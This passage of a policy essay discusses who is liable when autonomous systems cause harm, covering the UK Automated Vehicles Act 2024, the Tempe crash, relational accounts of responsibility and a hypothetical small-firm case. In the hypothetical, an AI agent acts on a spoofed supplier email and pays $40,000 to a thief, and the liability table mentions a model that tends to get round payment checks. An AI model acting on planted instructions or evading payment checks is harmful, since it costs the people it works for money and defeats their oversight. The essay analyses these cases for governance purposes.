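The government must authorise a self-driving feature for particular places and circumstances. A company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, then takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. If the car drives badly, a regulator can fine the company, order changes, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The person in the driving seat becomes the *user-in-charge*. While the feature is on, she is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, though she must still insure it and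 keep it roadworthy. If the car asks her to take over, she becomes responsible for the driving once a set period has passed. If a feature needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must deal with problems during the journey.

Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured cyclist doesn't have to find out which company wrote the software. The government has been introducing the 2024 Act in stages, and in 2025 it was aiming to finish in the second half of 2027.

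The Act would not have protected Vasquez. Her job was to monitor the car and intervene, so by the Act's definition it wasn't travelling autonomously. The Act relieves people of blame only when they are no longer required to watch. A programmer who has to approve every edit is in a position much like Vasquez's, and a law for agents on the British model would hold the programmer accountable for edits approved without reading.

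### Whether relational accounts spread blame too thinly

Kropp and Renner argue that responsibility can't belong to individual actors, human or digital, because it arises from the relations between them. This view makes an accident like the one in Tempe easier to understand. The designers, the managers who cut the crew, the driver and the state that allowed the tests all contributed, so a full explanation has to include them all. But if everyone in a network is responsible, nobody in particular may be held liable.

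Kropp and Renner offer part of an answer by distinguishing responsibility, which concerns what people ought to do in future, from accountability, which means answering for what has already happened. They warn that both become more fragmented when a network is poorly coordinated, because its members know too little about one another. A law can therefore use the relational account to identify everyone who could have prevented a harm, and still name one party who must compensate the victim first.

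Suppose the small firm's agent receives an email on Saturday that appears to come from a supplier and gives new bank details. The agent updates its records and pays $40,000 to a thief. The firm's settings name the bookkeeper as the agent's supervisor, but nobody has told her what that involves, and she is at home.

| Party | What it controlled | When it should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Whether the agent could pay a new account without approval | First, in every case |
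| The company that hosts the agent | Default settings, payment limits, alerts | If a limit failed, or if unattended payments were on by default |
| The model's developer | Training, and what it disclosed about the model | If it knew that the model tended to get round payment checks and gave no warning |
| The bookkeeper | Nothing until Monday | Not at all |

The supplier did nothing wrong and normally still has a right to its money, so the firm should pay it and then recover what it can from the others. The firm can't defend itself by arguing that the agent acted alone. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds. A Canadian tribunal called the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions a remarkable submission, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

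In this case the relational account assigns blame better than simply blaming the person closest to the agent, the bookkeeper, but only because the table lists what each party controlled. Without that list, the firm could blame the host, the host could blame the developer, and the developer could blame the firm's settings. The firm may also have signed a contract under which the host accepts no liability. IMDA advises organisations to clarify such terms, but a small firm usually has to accept the contract as written, so a legislature may need to decide which duties a host can't contract out of.

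### A different job for each rule

The thief might also have used an AI model, perhaps a copy of stolen weights, to write a convincing email. No rule about the firm's settings would have affected him. Rules for models work best for abilities that people can copy and redeploy, because the rules can apply before the first copy leaves the developer. They suit rare and dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems. They are much less useful for controlling abilities that almost any useful agent has, such as sending money or filling in forms.

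Rules on permissions, oversight and liability should apply to deployments. The harm on Saturday depended on a payment limit that nobody had set and a supervisor who didn't know her job, and the firm could have corrected both without changing the model. Such rules don't require an inspector in every office, because a firm that knows it will have to pay the supplier first has a good reason to set the limit itself.

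Levels work best as a means of communication. MSD, a drug company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses five levels of agency to decide how much scrutiny a proposed agent gets before deployment. Agents at low levels get a quick check, and those at the highest need software that enforces the company's policies while they run. A level could also help the small firm's owner. If her screen showed on Friday that the agent was about to run with no approver, she would at least know to ask what it could spend. But the level shouldn't determine who pays for a mistake, since she can change it with one click.
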